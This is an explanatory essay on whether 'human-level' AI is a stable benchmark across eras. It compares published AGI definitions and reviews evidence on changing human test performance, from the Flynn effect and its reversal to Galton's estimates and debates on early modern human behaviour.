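# Is "human-level general intelligence" a coherent benchmark across different eras and economies?

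## What does "human-level" compare a machine with?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine that can do approximately everything a human can do, a definition that follows AI Impacts (2014), a research project that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad competence, human-like or better, at many kinds of task, and many people use the two terms almost interchangeably. Forecasters give dates for both, and companies write AGI into mission statements and even contracts. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel must verify any OpenAI claim to have reached AGI (Scientific American, *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*). In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's newest model, Astra, might begin the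 AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek digest of a Bloomberg article.

Human abilities differ from person to person, and they may also differ between centuries and economies. A "human-level" benchmark, however, assumes a fixed level for machines to reach.

A capable farmer in the year 1300 could plan a season's planting, judge the weather, bargain at market and know his neighbours well enough to predict what they would do, but he probably couldn't read. Would he count as human-level under the definitions of AGI now in use?

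*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a "well-educated adult" as its standard and turns this into a long list of tasks in ten areas, with each area worth 10% of the total score. Its sample questions include the aims of the Congress of Vienna in 1815, the name of the president of the United States, and the net force on an object moving at constant velocity. Even with a good interpreter, the farmer would lose roughly a quarter of the marks, including all those for reading and writing, most of those for mathematics, and those for four of the five parts of general knowledge.

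The farmer does no better under *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts machines into "Levels of AGI" by the share of skilled adults they outperform. No level requires physical ability, so his ploughing and reaping don't count. The paper compares machines' English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, which excludes him. His nearest match on the scale is the "unskilled human" of Level 1, a poor fit because he has the skills to run a farm.

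Other definitions would exclude him along with everyone now alive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts and experienced forecasters, sets the bar at beating the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. To meet it, one person would have to be better than nine in ten accountants at accounting, better than nine in ten translators at translation, and so on for every other such occupation.

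The farmer might well pass a definition based on the ability to learn. Morris and colleagues cite the roboticist Murray Shanahan, for whom AGI is an AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". If the farmer could have learned to read, calculate and draft contracts with schooling, he was at human level all along.

These definitions were written to assess machines, not medieval farmers, but the farmer was human. If a machine that matched everything he did with his mind would still fall short of "human-level", the word "human" must refer to some narrower group of people, and most definitions do not fully state which group.

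### Five blanks

A comparison between a machine and people can be checked only if it specifies which people, at what date, on which tasks, with which tools and at what cost. Writers on AGI have noticed most of these requirements. AI Impacts asked whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level, or whether it must also come at a human price. It also imagined a machine that replaces every hairdresser while giving slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts. If that machine does not count as human-level, machines could replace all workers without ever reaching human level. If it does count, it is hard to say where to draw the line, since buyers already prefer many machine-made products to handmade ones. A few diners may also always insist on a human waiter, and a definition that requires machines to win every job would then fail because of a preference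 with little practical importance.

AI Impacts did not ask which human it had in mind. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Neither source lists the date of the comparison among the things to specify.

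The table below sets out eight definitions from 1950 to 2026, with "blank" marking any detail that a definition leaves open. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and has to tell which one is the machine. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future arms races, made the first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, is the source of one of the two definitions from 2026.

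| Definition | Wording | People | Date | Tasks | Tools | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes an "average interrogator" has no "more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification" | A person playing the same game (the interrogator is only the judge) | blank | Typed conversation | blank | blank |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge | "The human brain" | blank | Nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence | blank | blank |
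| OpenAI charter, 2018 | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | "Humans" | blank | Most economically valuable work | blank | blank |
| AI Impacts surveys, from 2016 | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "Human workers" | blank | Every task, except where being human is itself the advantage | None for the machine; blank for the workers | Below that of human workers |
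| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" (the "Competent" level; higher levels sit at the 90th and 99th) | Adults who have the skill in question | blank | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | blank | blank |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | A well-educated adult | blank, though the questions belong to the present | A list in ten cognitive areas | blank | blank |
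| Burnell and colleagues, 2026 | "the percentage of people from the human sample the system outperforms" | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | Whenever researchers draw the sample | Unpublished tests of ten mental faculties | The same for people and machine | blank |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" | Professionals in each occupation | 2025 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation | blank | At most five times that of equivalent human labour |

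Only the Forecasting Research Institute names a year, but its wording is inconsistent. A footnote on the same page describes the standard as top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder to meet than the 90th percentile, covers a looser set of tasks and sets no limit on cost. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* page was vaguer still, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" without even specifying the tasks. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that OpenAI's 2026 principles give AGI less prominence than its charter did.

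Small changes in the tasks being compared can matter a great deal. The fourth AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026, kept the standard of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The surveys have also long included a question about "full automation of labor", which AI Impacts defines as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two sound nearly equivalent, yet the researchers surveyed dated them 56 years apart, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. In Gubrud's definition, the tasks depend on the machines already in use. He counted only operations where a human intelligence "would otherwise be needed", so every job that ordinary automation takes over drops out of the comparison.

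The people column doesn't show whether a definition compares a machine with one person or with everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with one person. They reject what they call a superhuman aggregate of all educated people's knowledge and skills, and describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". The charter and the Forecasting Research Institute compare it with something close to the whole workforce. Morris and colleagues fall in between, since their skilled adults are a different group for each task, and few individuals can be at the median of all those groups at once.

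AI Impacts noted that a machine at least as good as a person at each mental skill would in practice be far better at many of them, so the first "human-level" machine may look "very super-human". A looser standard would let a machine's strengths make up for its gaps, but AI Impacts thought that standard was hard to define usefully. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so under this standard even a microscope might count as superhuman.

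The comparison also depends on which tools each side may use. Burnell and colleagues give people and machines the same access to external tools, but they would test a machine together with any tools its makers have built in, which they admit is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The AI Impacts surveys specify an "unaided" machine but don't specify whether the human worker may use a spreadsheet. The "2025 performance" of the professionals in the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison presumably includes the help of the software they had that year.

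Whether cost should count in the comparison depends on its purpose. AI Impacts argued that human-level ability at any price is what matters for judging how people will react to such a machine, or whether it might acquire resources illicitly. For questions about jobs and economic growth, the machine has to do the work about as cheaply as a person.

### Rank in a crowd, or tasks on a list

Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same tests and reporting what share of the people each machine beats. This score is norm-referenced, meaning it gives a performer's rank within a reference population, as an IQ score does. Hendrycks and colleagues list tasks, check which ones the machine can do and add up the marks, with 100% signifying AGI. Much like a driving test, this score is criterion-referenced, because it records which tasks a performer can do regardless of who else can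 do them.

When the reference population changes, only a machine's norm-referenced score changes. The criterion-referenced score is the number of tasks the machine solves, and the norm-referenced score is the share of the reference population that solves fewer. If a machine solves 60 out of 100 tasks and 70% of today's adults solve fewer than 60, it is at the 70th percentile, above the median adult. If only 40% of adults solve fewer than 60 a generation later, the same machine with the same answers is at the 40th percentile, below the median.

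A list of tasks still depends partly on the population at the time it is written. Hendrycks and colleagues chose general knowledge that is familiar to most well-educated people, or important enough that most adults have met it. Someone compiling the list in 1300 would have chosen other questions, and someone compiling it in 2125 may leave out the Congress of Vienna. Once the items are chosen, a rise or fall in everyone else's ability does not change the score.

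A norm can also be fixed at a particular date. Rank among the professionals of 2025 is as stable a standard as a list of tasks, because the 2025 distribution will never change. In practice, though, nobody in 2040 will be able to give the professionals of 2025 a new test, so the comparison will depend on whatever records of their work survive.

Some thresholds don't refer to human performance. METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and its short survey of definitions, *AGI*, mentions $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output. For its own purposes, METR prefers a threshold of AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work "at an expert level", including projects that last months. The word "expert" again makes a group of people the standard of comparison.

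### Three meanings of "coherent"

People who call the human-level benchmark incoherent may be making any of three complaints, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

One complaint is that the phrase has no definite meaning. A benchmark has a definite meaning if two informed people who agree on all the facts about a machine would also agree on whether it has passed. The definition in OpenAI's charter fails this test, since the two could still disagree about which humans to compare the machine with and what counts as "most" work. Aguilera Briones applied a version of the test to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the result for the economic one was inconclusive for lack of evidence that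 the systems were replacing labour. The individual results deserve little weight, because one author chose the definitions, did all the scoring and relied on sources from 2024 and 2025, but the exercise illustrates how the same evidence can lead to opposite answers.

A separate complaint is that the benchmark is not constant, meaning that a machine that passes it in one decade might, unchanged, fail it in another. "Taller than the average adult" has a definite meaning in any year, but the height it requires differs from year to year.

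Two kinds of change can keep the comparison from staying constant, and writers often confuse them. The people being compared with the machine may become better or worse at the tasks, or the judges may raise their standards. Deni Ellis Béchard's article in Scientific American is about the judges. A friend of Béchard's suggested that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, perhaps superhuman, and Béchard cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines meet the existing definition. A thought experiment about 1995 is weak evidence, though Turing also expected judgments to change, in the opposite direction. He predicted that by the end of the century educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Neither observation is evidence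 about whether people's own abilities have changed.

The remaining objection is that nobody can measure whether a machine is human-level. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is fairly definite, and its date keeps it constant, but checking it would mean comparing a system with professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute avoids this comparison by asking when more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists. By contrast, researchers could in principle run Burnell and colleagues' tests within a year or two, but each new sample of adults might change the human benchmark. A test designed for people also may not measure the same ability in a machine.

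Four answers are worth testing against the evidence. The first is that the benchmark is stable because the human capacity to learn hasn't changed, and a farmer in 1300 had it as fully as anyone alive today. The second is that the benchmark changes, because what people can do depends on their schooling, tools and society. The third, more practical answer is that "human-level" becomes usable once whoever uses the term specifies the population, date, tasks and tools, and the cost where that matters. The fourth is that researchers should drop the comparison and measure machines on a scale that doesn't refer to humans.

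## Has the average person's test performance stayed the same over the past century?

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points per decade across the twentieth century. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the New Zealand researcher who documented it systematically in the 1980s. Scores for some abilities rose far more than for others, a few hardly changed, and in several countries scores have since begun to fall. These test records, which cover large groups of people over more than a century, are the best direct evidence on whether average human performance changes.

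### How norming hides a rise

The publisher of a new IQ test first gives it to a large sample of people, ideally one that represents the whole population. As Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, explain, the sample's average raw score then becomes an IQ of 100 by convention, and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, becomes 15 points. Everyone who takes the test later gets a score relative to that sample:

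IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample average) ÷ sample standard deviation

Suppose the sample averages 40 correct answers with a standard deviation of 10. A person with 50 correct answers has an IQ of 115, and a person with 20 has an IQ of 70. About two-thirds of the sample score between 85 and 115.

Publishers revise IQ tests every decade or two and norm each revision on a new sample, whose average they set to 100. The average IQ is therefore 100 in every generation, however well or badly that generation performs. A rise shows up only when the same people take an old version and a new one. If a group averages 100 on the new norms and 108 on the old, the newer sample must have outperformed the older one by eight points.

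Flynn's *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984) combined 73 studies in which about 7,500 people had taken two tests with different norms. The tests were editions of the Stanford-Binet and the Wechsler, the standard IQ tests in the United States. Each new sample used to set the norms performed better than the one before, gaining a total of 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year. Psychologists had noticed rising scores as early as the 1930s, but most attributed the rise to statistical artefacts or sampling error, according to Pietschnig and Voracek.

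Sampling error became a poor explanation for the gains once Flynn had data from other countries. In 1984, as he recalls in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* (2007), he received Dutch data showing that conscripts had gained about 21 points between 1952 and 1982. Conscript records are unusually good evidence because armies test most of a country's young men and often keep the same test for decades, so scores can be compared without converting between old and new norms. *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987) reported gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation.

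### Thirty points in a century

Two meta-analyses give similar figures for the rise. *The Flynn Effect* (Trahan et al., 2014) pooled 285 studies in which a total of 14,031 people took two tests with different norms. It found a gain of 2.31 points per decade, or 2.93 when only modern editions of the Stanford-Binet and Wechsler tests were included. Pietschnig and Voracek pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013, and found a gain of 2.8 points per decade.

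Sixteen of those 31 countries are European and only three are African, so there is much less evidence from outside the industrial world. In *IQ on the Rise*, Daley and colleagues (2003) compared the scores of children tested in 1984 and 1998 in Embu, a rural area of Kenya. Scores rose there too, with the largest gain on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the missing or next pattern in a set of shapes. Pietschnig and Voracek put the Kenyan gain at about 1.8 points a year, six times the usual American rate.

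A drift of 0.3 points a year is too slow to notice from one year to the next, but it adds up to 30 points over a century. The average person of the 1920s would therefore score 70 on today's norms, which is two standard deviations below the mean, or roughly the 2nd percentile. Conversely, the average person today would score 130 on the norms of the 1920s, higher than nearly 98% of people then.

The result depends heavily on the type of test. The table uses Pietschnig and Voracek's annual gains. Its last column is simple arithmetic that assumes a constant rate for a hundred years and a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

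| Type of test | What people have to do | Gain per year | Average person of a century ago, on today's norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Reason with almost no prior knowledge, for example find the next number in a series | 0.41 points | IQ 59, below the 1st percentile |
| Spatial | Rotate shapes in the mind | 0.30 points | IQ 70, 2nd percentile |
| Full-scale | A mixture of subtests | 0.28 points | IQ 72, 3rd percentile |
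| Crystallised | Answer questions of knowledge, such as the meaning of a word or the capital of a country | 0.21 points | IQ 79, 8th percentile |

The rate of increase has varied. Full-scale scores rose by only 0.8 points per decade early in the century, then by 7.2 in the 1920s and early 1930s. Gains slowed to 2.1 points per decade around the Second World War, recovered to 3.0 until the mid-1970s and have been about 2.3 since. Pietschnig and Voracek suspect that hunger and stress held scores back during the war, though they did not test this. Scores on knowledge tests almost stopped rising after 1987.

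The rise in IQ scores happened during a particular period, so we can't use its rate to estimate what people could do before it began. If scores had always risen by 0.3 points a year, a farmer in 1300 would have had an IQ of about minus 118, which is meaningless.

Within that period, though, a machine that matched the average test-taker of 1926 and never changed would have dropped from the 50th percentile to about the 2nd on a norm-referenced benchmark.

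### Why Flynn rejected the literal reading

Psychologists have traditionally treated an IQ of 70 as the upper limit for intellectual disability. Flynn estimated that the average American in 1900 would score between 50 and 70 on current norms. Taken literally, this would mean that at least half the country was intellectually disabled, which he thought absurd. People with an intellectual disability have trouble coping with everyday life, and most people in 1900 coped well. Flynn described their intelligence as "anchored in everyday reality".

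Flynn's own explanation starts from the questions on which people improved. The Wechsler test for children has a subtest called Similarities, which asks what two things have in common. American children gained 24 points on it in 55 years, against about three points on Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information (a test of general knowledge). Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, Flynn says, a boy in 1900 would have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a boy in 2007 will say that both are mammals. Examiners give full marks for the second answer and none for the first. The boy in 1900 may have known that both animals bear live young, but it wouldn't have occurred to him that anybody wanted to hear something so trivial.

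Flynn attributes the change to the spread of scientific thinking, which got people used to sorting the world into abstract categories and applying logic to things they could not see or handle. He thinks the same change explains the gains on Raven's matrices, whose shapes don't represent anything. The boy of 1900 is imagined, so the argument depends mainly on the pattern of gains across subtests.

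That pattern is hard to reconcile with a general rise in intelligence. People who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*, for general intelligence. If *g* had risen, scores should have risen most on the subtests most strongly correlated with it. Yet Similarities and Information are about equally correlated with *g*, and the gain on Similarities was twelve times as large. Flynn compares this to athletics. Good sprinters are usually good high jumpers, but if young people come to find sprinting romantic and high jumping boring, sprint times will improve while high jump results stay the same.

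Pietschnig and Voracek also conclude that the gains were not in *g*, but their reasoning is open to question. They assumed that knowledge tests are the most closely tied to *g* and fluid tests the least, and found that fluid scores had risen faster. Flynn, however, describes Raven's matrices, the classic fluid test, as closely tied to *g*, and a researcher who adopted his ranking would interpret the same gains differently.

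The two sources also differ on knowledge. Pietschnig and Voracek's average gain on knowledge tests would come to more than 11 points over 55 years, compared with the three points Flynn reports. Flynn's figure is for American children, whereas the meta-analysis includes adults and many other countries. In German-speaking countries, people gained about as much on knowledge tests as people in English-speaking countries did on tests of fluid intelligence. Whether general knowledge stayed the same therefore depends on the country.

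Flynn also cites evidence from outside IQ tests. Between 1971 and 2002, American fourth and eighth graders improved at reading by the equivalent of almost four IQ points, but twelfth graders barely improved. In mathematics, younger pupils gained almost seven points and twelfth graders gained nothing. Flynn thinks the reading results explain why a new school-leaver discussing a novel with his grandfather has no reason to find him slow. On a scale of everyday coping skills, children were no better at communicating or socialising than a sample tested in 1984, and they scored worse on daily living, partly because the scale still included sewing and hemming clothes. Because this comparison begins in 1984, it can't establish how well people coped in 1900, but it does show that IQ can rise without any gain in practical competence.

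### Does the same score mean the same ability?

To compare the abilities of two generations by their scores, psychologists have to assume that a test works in the same way for both. They call this condition measurement invariance. In the usual statistical model, a person's expected score on a subtest is

expected score = *a* + *b* × ability

where *b* is how strongly the score depends on the ability and *a* is a starting level that has nothing to do with it. Invariance requires *a* and *b* to be the same in both generations. If *a* has risen, a person today will outscore an equally able person from 1930. The boy who answers "mammals" has a higher *a* on Similarities, because he has learned which kind of answer earns marks.

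Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked this assumption on five data sets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. The longest comparison was between Estonian schoolchildren tested in the 1930s and in 1998. A single model with the same *a* and *b* for each subtest did not fit both generations. It would have fitted if a rise in the underlying abilities had produced all the gains. On some subtests, people in the later group scored higher or lower than people of equal ability in the earlier group. Wicherts and colleagues concluded that the assumption of invariance across generations was untenable.

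Guessing can raise scores without any rise in ability. On a timed multiple-choice test, a person who guesses at the hard questions will outscore an equally able person who leaves them blank. Pietschnig and Voracek cite two studies in which increased guessing accounted for part of the rise in scores. Substantial gains remained after the researchers allowed for guessing, and scores were already rising before the spread of the timed group tests that encourage it.

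The average person of the 1920s would score at the 2nd percentile on a modern test. Because invariance fails, some unknown part of the gap between people then and people today comes from the way the test works, so the score doesn't show that the average person then had less ability than almost anyone today. The distinction between score and ability matters less for the human-level benchmark. Tests of machines also count correct answers, and matching the average person now takes more of them, whatever the reason.

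### What a year of school adds

Schooling is the best-documented cause of higher scores. People with more education have higher IQs, but this alone doesn't show that schooling raises IQ, since children with high scores also tend to stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore pooled only studies that had a way to separate these two effects, covering 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people. The estimates vary a good deal between the three methods these studies used.

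Some researchers tested the same people before and after they got different amounts of education, often decades apart, and compared people with equal early scores. Each extra year of education was associated with a gain of 1.2 points. Other researchers used changes in schooling laws. In the 1960s, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in some municipalities earlier than in others, and each extra year raised young men's later scores on the army's test by about 3.7 points. The average effect across all such reforms was 2.1 points. The remaining studies used the birthday cutoff for starting school, which puts children of almost the same age into different grades. Their estimate was the largest, at 5.2 points.

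The smaller figures are more useful for explaining a century of change. Nearly all the children in the cutoff studies were still at school, and nobody had checked whether their advantage lasted. But in the studies of school reforms, the effect was still present at about age 70.

Schooling could explain five to ten of the 30 points if people in some country now spend five more years in education than their great-grandparents did, and each year adds one or two points. This estimate depends on every year adding as much as the one before. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested this, and they thought it more likely that the benefit shrinks with each additional year. They also could not tell whether school raises general intelligence or only the skills that the tests require.

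Gains in infants and preschool children point to causes besides schooling. So does the fact that gains were largest on fluid tests, which depend least on what schools teach. Pietschnig and Voracek think education certainly played a part but is unlikely to explain the whole rise, and they consider better nutrition and less infectious disease plausible contributors. Flynn adds a feedback effect he calls the social multiplier. As more people finish school and take demanding jobs, everyone else has to keep up as parents, colleagues and companions, which raises the average again. Nobody had tested this effect directly when Pietschnig and Voracek wrote.

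### Scores that have started to fall

Test scores have stopped rising in some of the countries with the best records. Flynn and Shayer (2017), in *IQ decline and Piaget*, found that scores in the Nordic countries had been falling since 1995, at a rate equivalent to 6.85 points over thirty years. In the United States, scores kept rising at their earlier rate of 0.3 points a year until at least 2014. The Netherlands had mild losses among secondary pupils and possible gains among adults. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites one review that found reversals in seven European countries and another analysis that found them in thirteen countries on several continents.

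A falling average makes the benchmark easier for a machine to meet. If Nordic scores fell by 6.85 points in thirty years, a machine that matched the average person at the start and never improved would outscore about two-thirds of people at the end.

One proposed genetic cause is that people with lower scores have more children, which lowers the average from one generation to the next. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using the military test scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 to compare brothers. If the cause were a change in which families have the most children, the national average would fall, but younger brothers would have no reason to score lower than older ones. But full brothers showed both the rise and the later decline, which began with men born after 1975. Their plain-language summary,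 *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), adds that low-scoring men had fewer children than others. Bratsberg and Rogeberg conclude that the environment drove both trends, but their data could not identify what in the environment had changed.

The comparison of brothers is strong evidence against a genetic cause, but it isn't evidence that younger brothers were less able, because a test that had become dated could produce the same result. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review published in June 2026, notes that the Norwegian decline was sharp in arithmetic and vocabulary. One group of researchers attributed it to social and technological change, including reliance on digital devices for calculation and a vocabulary test full of dated words. A young man who doesn't know a word that has dropped out of use isn't necessarily any less able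 to learn words. The review also describes a recent study of measurement invariance in the Norwegian armed forces, which suggests that changes in how the test works, along with people specialising in different mental skills, may explain the trend better than a change in intelligence.

Arithmetic is a harder case. If conscripts calculate less well because they always have a calculator with them, they have lost a skill, but with the calculator they can do more sums than their fathers could. Whether the human standard has gone up or down then depends on whether people may use their tools in the benchmark, which most definitions of human-level AI don't specify.

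Surveys of practical skills avoid some of these problems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tests adults aged 16 to 65 on tasks such as understanding a text or using numbers from a table. It links the scoring scale from one round to the next, so the average can rise or fall instead of being reset to 100. The latest round, published as *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive in a Changing World?* (2024), covered about 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies. Over roughly a decade, literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and stagnated or declined elsewhere. Numeracy rose in eight countries. Literacy typically fell most among the weakest readers, so the gap between weak and strong readers widened, which the averages don't show.

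In Denmark, conscripts' test scores have fallen or stagnated, while adult literacy has risen. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups differ in age and sex and were given different tasks. But whether "the average Dane" has improved depends on which test is used.

### Abilities that barely moved

In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it, either in the same order or backwards. The task has hardly changed since the early twentieth century, and it needs no schooling beyond knowing the digits. *The magical numbers 7 and 4 are resistant to the Flynn effect* (Gignac, 2015) compared adult samples across 85 years and found no meaningful increase in scores. Since the 1920s, adults have been able to repeat between six and seven digits forwards and about five backwards. Over much the same period, scores on fluid reasoning tests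 rose by more than two standard deviations.

The digit span results also make it less likely that the Flynn effect was a general improvement in the brain. Better food and health ought to help short-term memory as well as reasoning, unless neither affects memory for digits. Familiarity with abstract puzzles would help with matrices but do little for recalling a string of numbers.

*Were the Victorians cleverer than us?* (Woodley, te Nijenhuis and Murphy, 2013) argues from reaction times that general intelligence has fallen by about 14 IQ points since Victorian times, while the Flynn effect was raising test scores. In the 1880s, the scientist Francis Galton measured how quickly visitors to his London laboratory responded to a signal, and the men averaged a little over 180 milliseconds. Modern studies often find about 250. The paper treats this difference as a real slowing and infers a drop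 in intelligence from it, because people with faster reactions tend to have slightly higher IQs.

Dodonova and Dodonov (2013), in *Is there any evidence of historical slowing of reaction time?*, objected that the studies being compared used different equipment, signals and procedures, any of which can shift the result by tens of milliseconds. Computers also add a delay between the key press and the recorded time. When Woods and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults, the average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after they subtracted the hardware delay. That removes more than half of the supposed slowing, and differences between Galton's apparatus and modern ones could account for much of the rest. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that reaction times have changed at all. The case for a change in intelligence is even weaker,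 because reaction time correlates only modestly with intelligence and many other things affect how fast a person presses a key.

Over the past century, the number of digits an average adult can hold in mind stayed constant, and reaction speed may have as well. Vocabulary, general knowledge and arithmetic scores changed by different amounts in different countries, and in some places they are now declining. Performance on abstract classification and unfamiliar visual puzzles rose so much that the average performer of the 1920s would rank near the bottom today. A machine that matched the average adult of 1925 would still be average in digit span, but it would trail more than 99% of people in fluid reasoning if the average rate of gain held for the whole century.

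## Were people in the distant past born with the same abilities?

People who lived before the twentieth century never took intelligence tests, so researchers have to infer their abilities from records of famous people, tools, skulls and, since about 2010, DNA. They want to know whether a baby born thousands of years ago would have done about as well as one born today if modern parents and teachers had raised and taught it. The argument that "human-level" is a stable benchmark assumes it would.

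### Psychic unity and the Athenians

Nineteenth-century anthropologists used the term "psychic unity of mankind" for the view that people everywhere share the same basic mental make-up. The German ethnologist Adolf Bastian argued from *Der Mensch in der Geschichte* (1860) onwards that peoples who never met have similar myths and customs because all human minds produce the same elementary ideas, which local conditions then give different forms. In *Primitive Culture* (1871), the English anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed to treat mankind as "homogeneous in nature, though placed in different grades of civilization".

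Tylor still ranked societies from savage to civilised. Franz Boas, who founded academic anthropology in the United States, attacked the idea that such rankings reflect inborn ability. He pointed out in *The Mind of Primitive Man* (1911) that some peoples built cities a few thousand years before others, a short delay compared with the age of the species. Accidents of history could easily explain this delay.

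Psychic unity is a claim about the kinds of thought people are capable of. Two populations could share every kind of mental process and still differ in how well the average person reasons. Francis Galton believed that some populations did differ in this way. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he concluded that the ancient Athenians had been nearly two grades above his fellow Victorians in ability, on a scale with seven main grades above the average and seven below.

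Galton counted 14 "illustrious" men from Athens and its surroundings between 530 and 430 BC, including Pericles, Socrates and Sophocles. He estimated that 67,500 free-born men reached the age of 26 in that century, so about one in 4,800 was illustrious. Among Britons, he used the word for only about one man in a million.

To estimate average ability from these rates, he assumed that ability follows a bell curve. On that curve, a man must be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average to rank as one in a million, and about 3.5 above it to rank as one in 4,800. If becoming illustrious took the same ability in both peoples, and ability varied equally in both, the average Athenian must have been about 1.2 standard deviations higher, or 18 points on a modern IQ scale.

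Galton's argument is weak where it assumes that Athenians and Britons needed the same level of ability to become illustrious. If he had called one Briton in 100,000 illustrious, the gap would have shrunk from 18 points to 11 without any change in either population. Athens also offered far more chances per person to become famous. Its citizens elected ten generals every year and staged new plays in public competitions, while slaves, whom Galton left out of his count, did much of the work. A gifted Victorian mill-hand had no comparable chance of becoming famous. The fame of the 14 men also depends on the scribes who copied their works or biographies, and on the schools that kept teaching them.

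Galton also picked Athens's most brilliant century after seeing how it turned out. The city soon stopped producing eminent men at that rate, although inherited ability can hardly vanish in a few generations. Galton blamed immigration, lax morals and a decline in marriage. A simpler explanation is that counts of eminent men mostly measure opportunity and reputation.

### Modern bodies, late cities

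Archaeologists have had a similar argument about much earlier people. Our species arose in Africa about 300,000 years ago, but cave paintings, carved figures and elaborate bone tools become common in Europe only after about 45,000 years ago. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, thinks the change was sudden and biological. In *The Dawn of Human Culture* (2002), he and Blake Edgar suggested that a genetic mutation about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain and made fully modern language possible. If he is right, a baby born 100,000 years ago could not have grown into an ordinary modern adult, however good its schooling.

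Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed the idea of a sudden revolution in human behaviour in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They listed the supposed signs of modern behaviour, such as stone blades, bone points, fishing, long-distance exchange and the use of pigment, and looked for the earliest African example of each. The examples were scattered over many sites and more than 200,000 years. In their view, the change appeared sudden only because archaeologists had dug far more in Europe, where modern humans arrived late and already had these habits. Later finds supported them. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, excavators found shell beads and pieces of ochre engraved with geometric patterns, all more than 70,000 years old.

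Klein's mutation also has a timing problem. The ancestors of some southern African peoples separated from other human lineages well over 100,000 years ago, and their descendants learn languages, mathematics and everything else that other people learn. A mutation that arose 50,000 years ago would have had to spread to all these populations after they had separated. The simpler explanation is that their common ancestors already had the capacity.

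If modern abilities originated early, we have to explain why people took about 50,000 years to settle in villages and start farming. The British archaeologist Colin Renfrew called this problem the sapient paradox. In *Neuroscience, evolution and the sapient paradox* (2008), he wrote that people with essentially modern genes had spread out of Africa by about 60,000 years ago, yet settled villages and farming appeared only within roughly the last 10,000 years.

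Climate is probably a large part of the reason farming began only after the last ice age. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in *Was agriculture impossible during the Pleistocene but mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001) that the ice age was too dry, too low in carbon dioxide and, above all, too changeable for anyone to live off crops. Once the climate settled, people in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas took up farming independently within a few thousand years. A change in climate would have affected all of these places, whereas a new mental ability would have had to evolve separately in each of them at about the same time.

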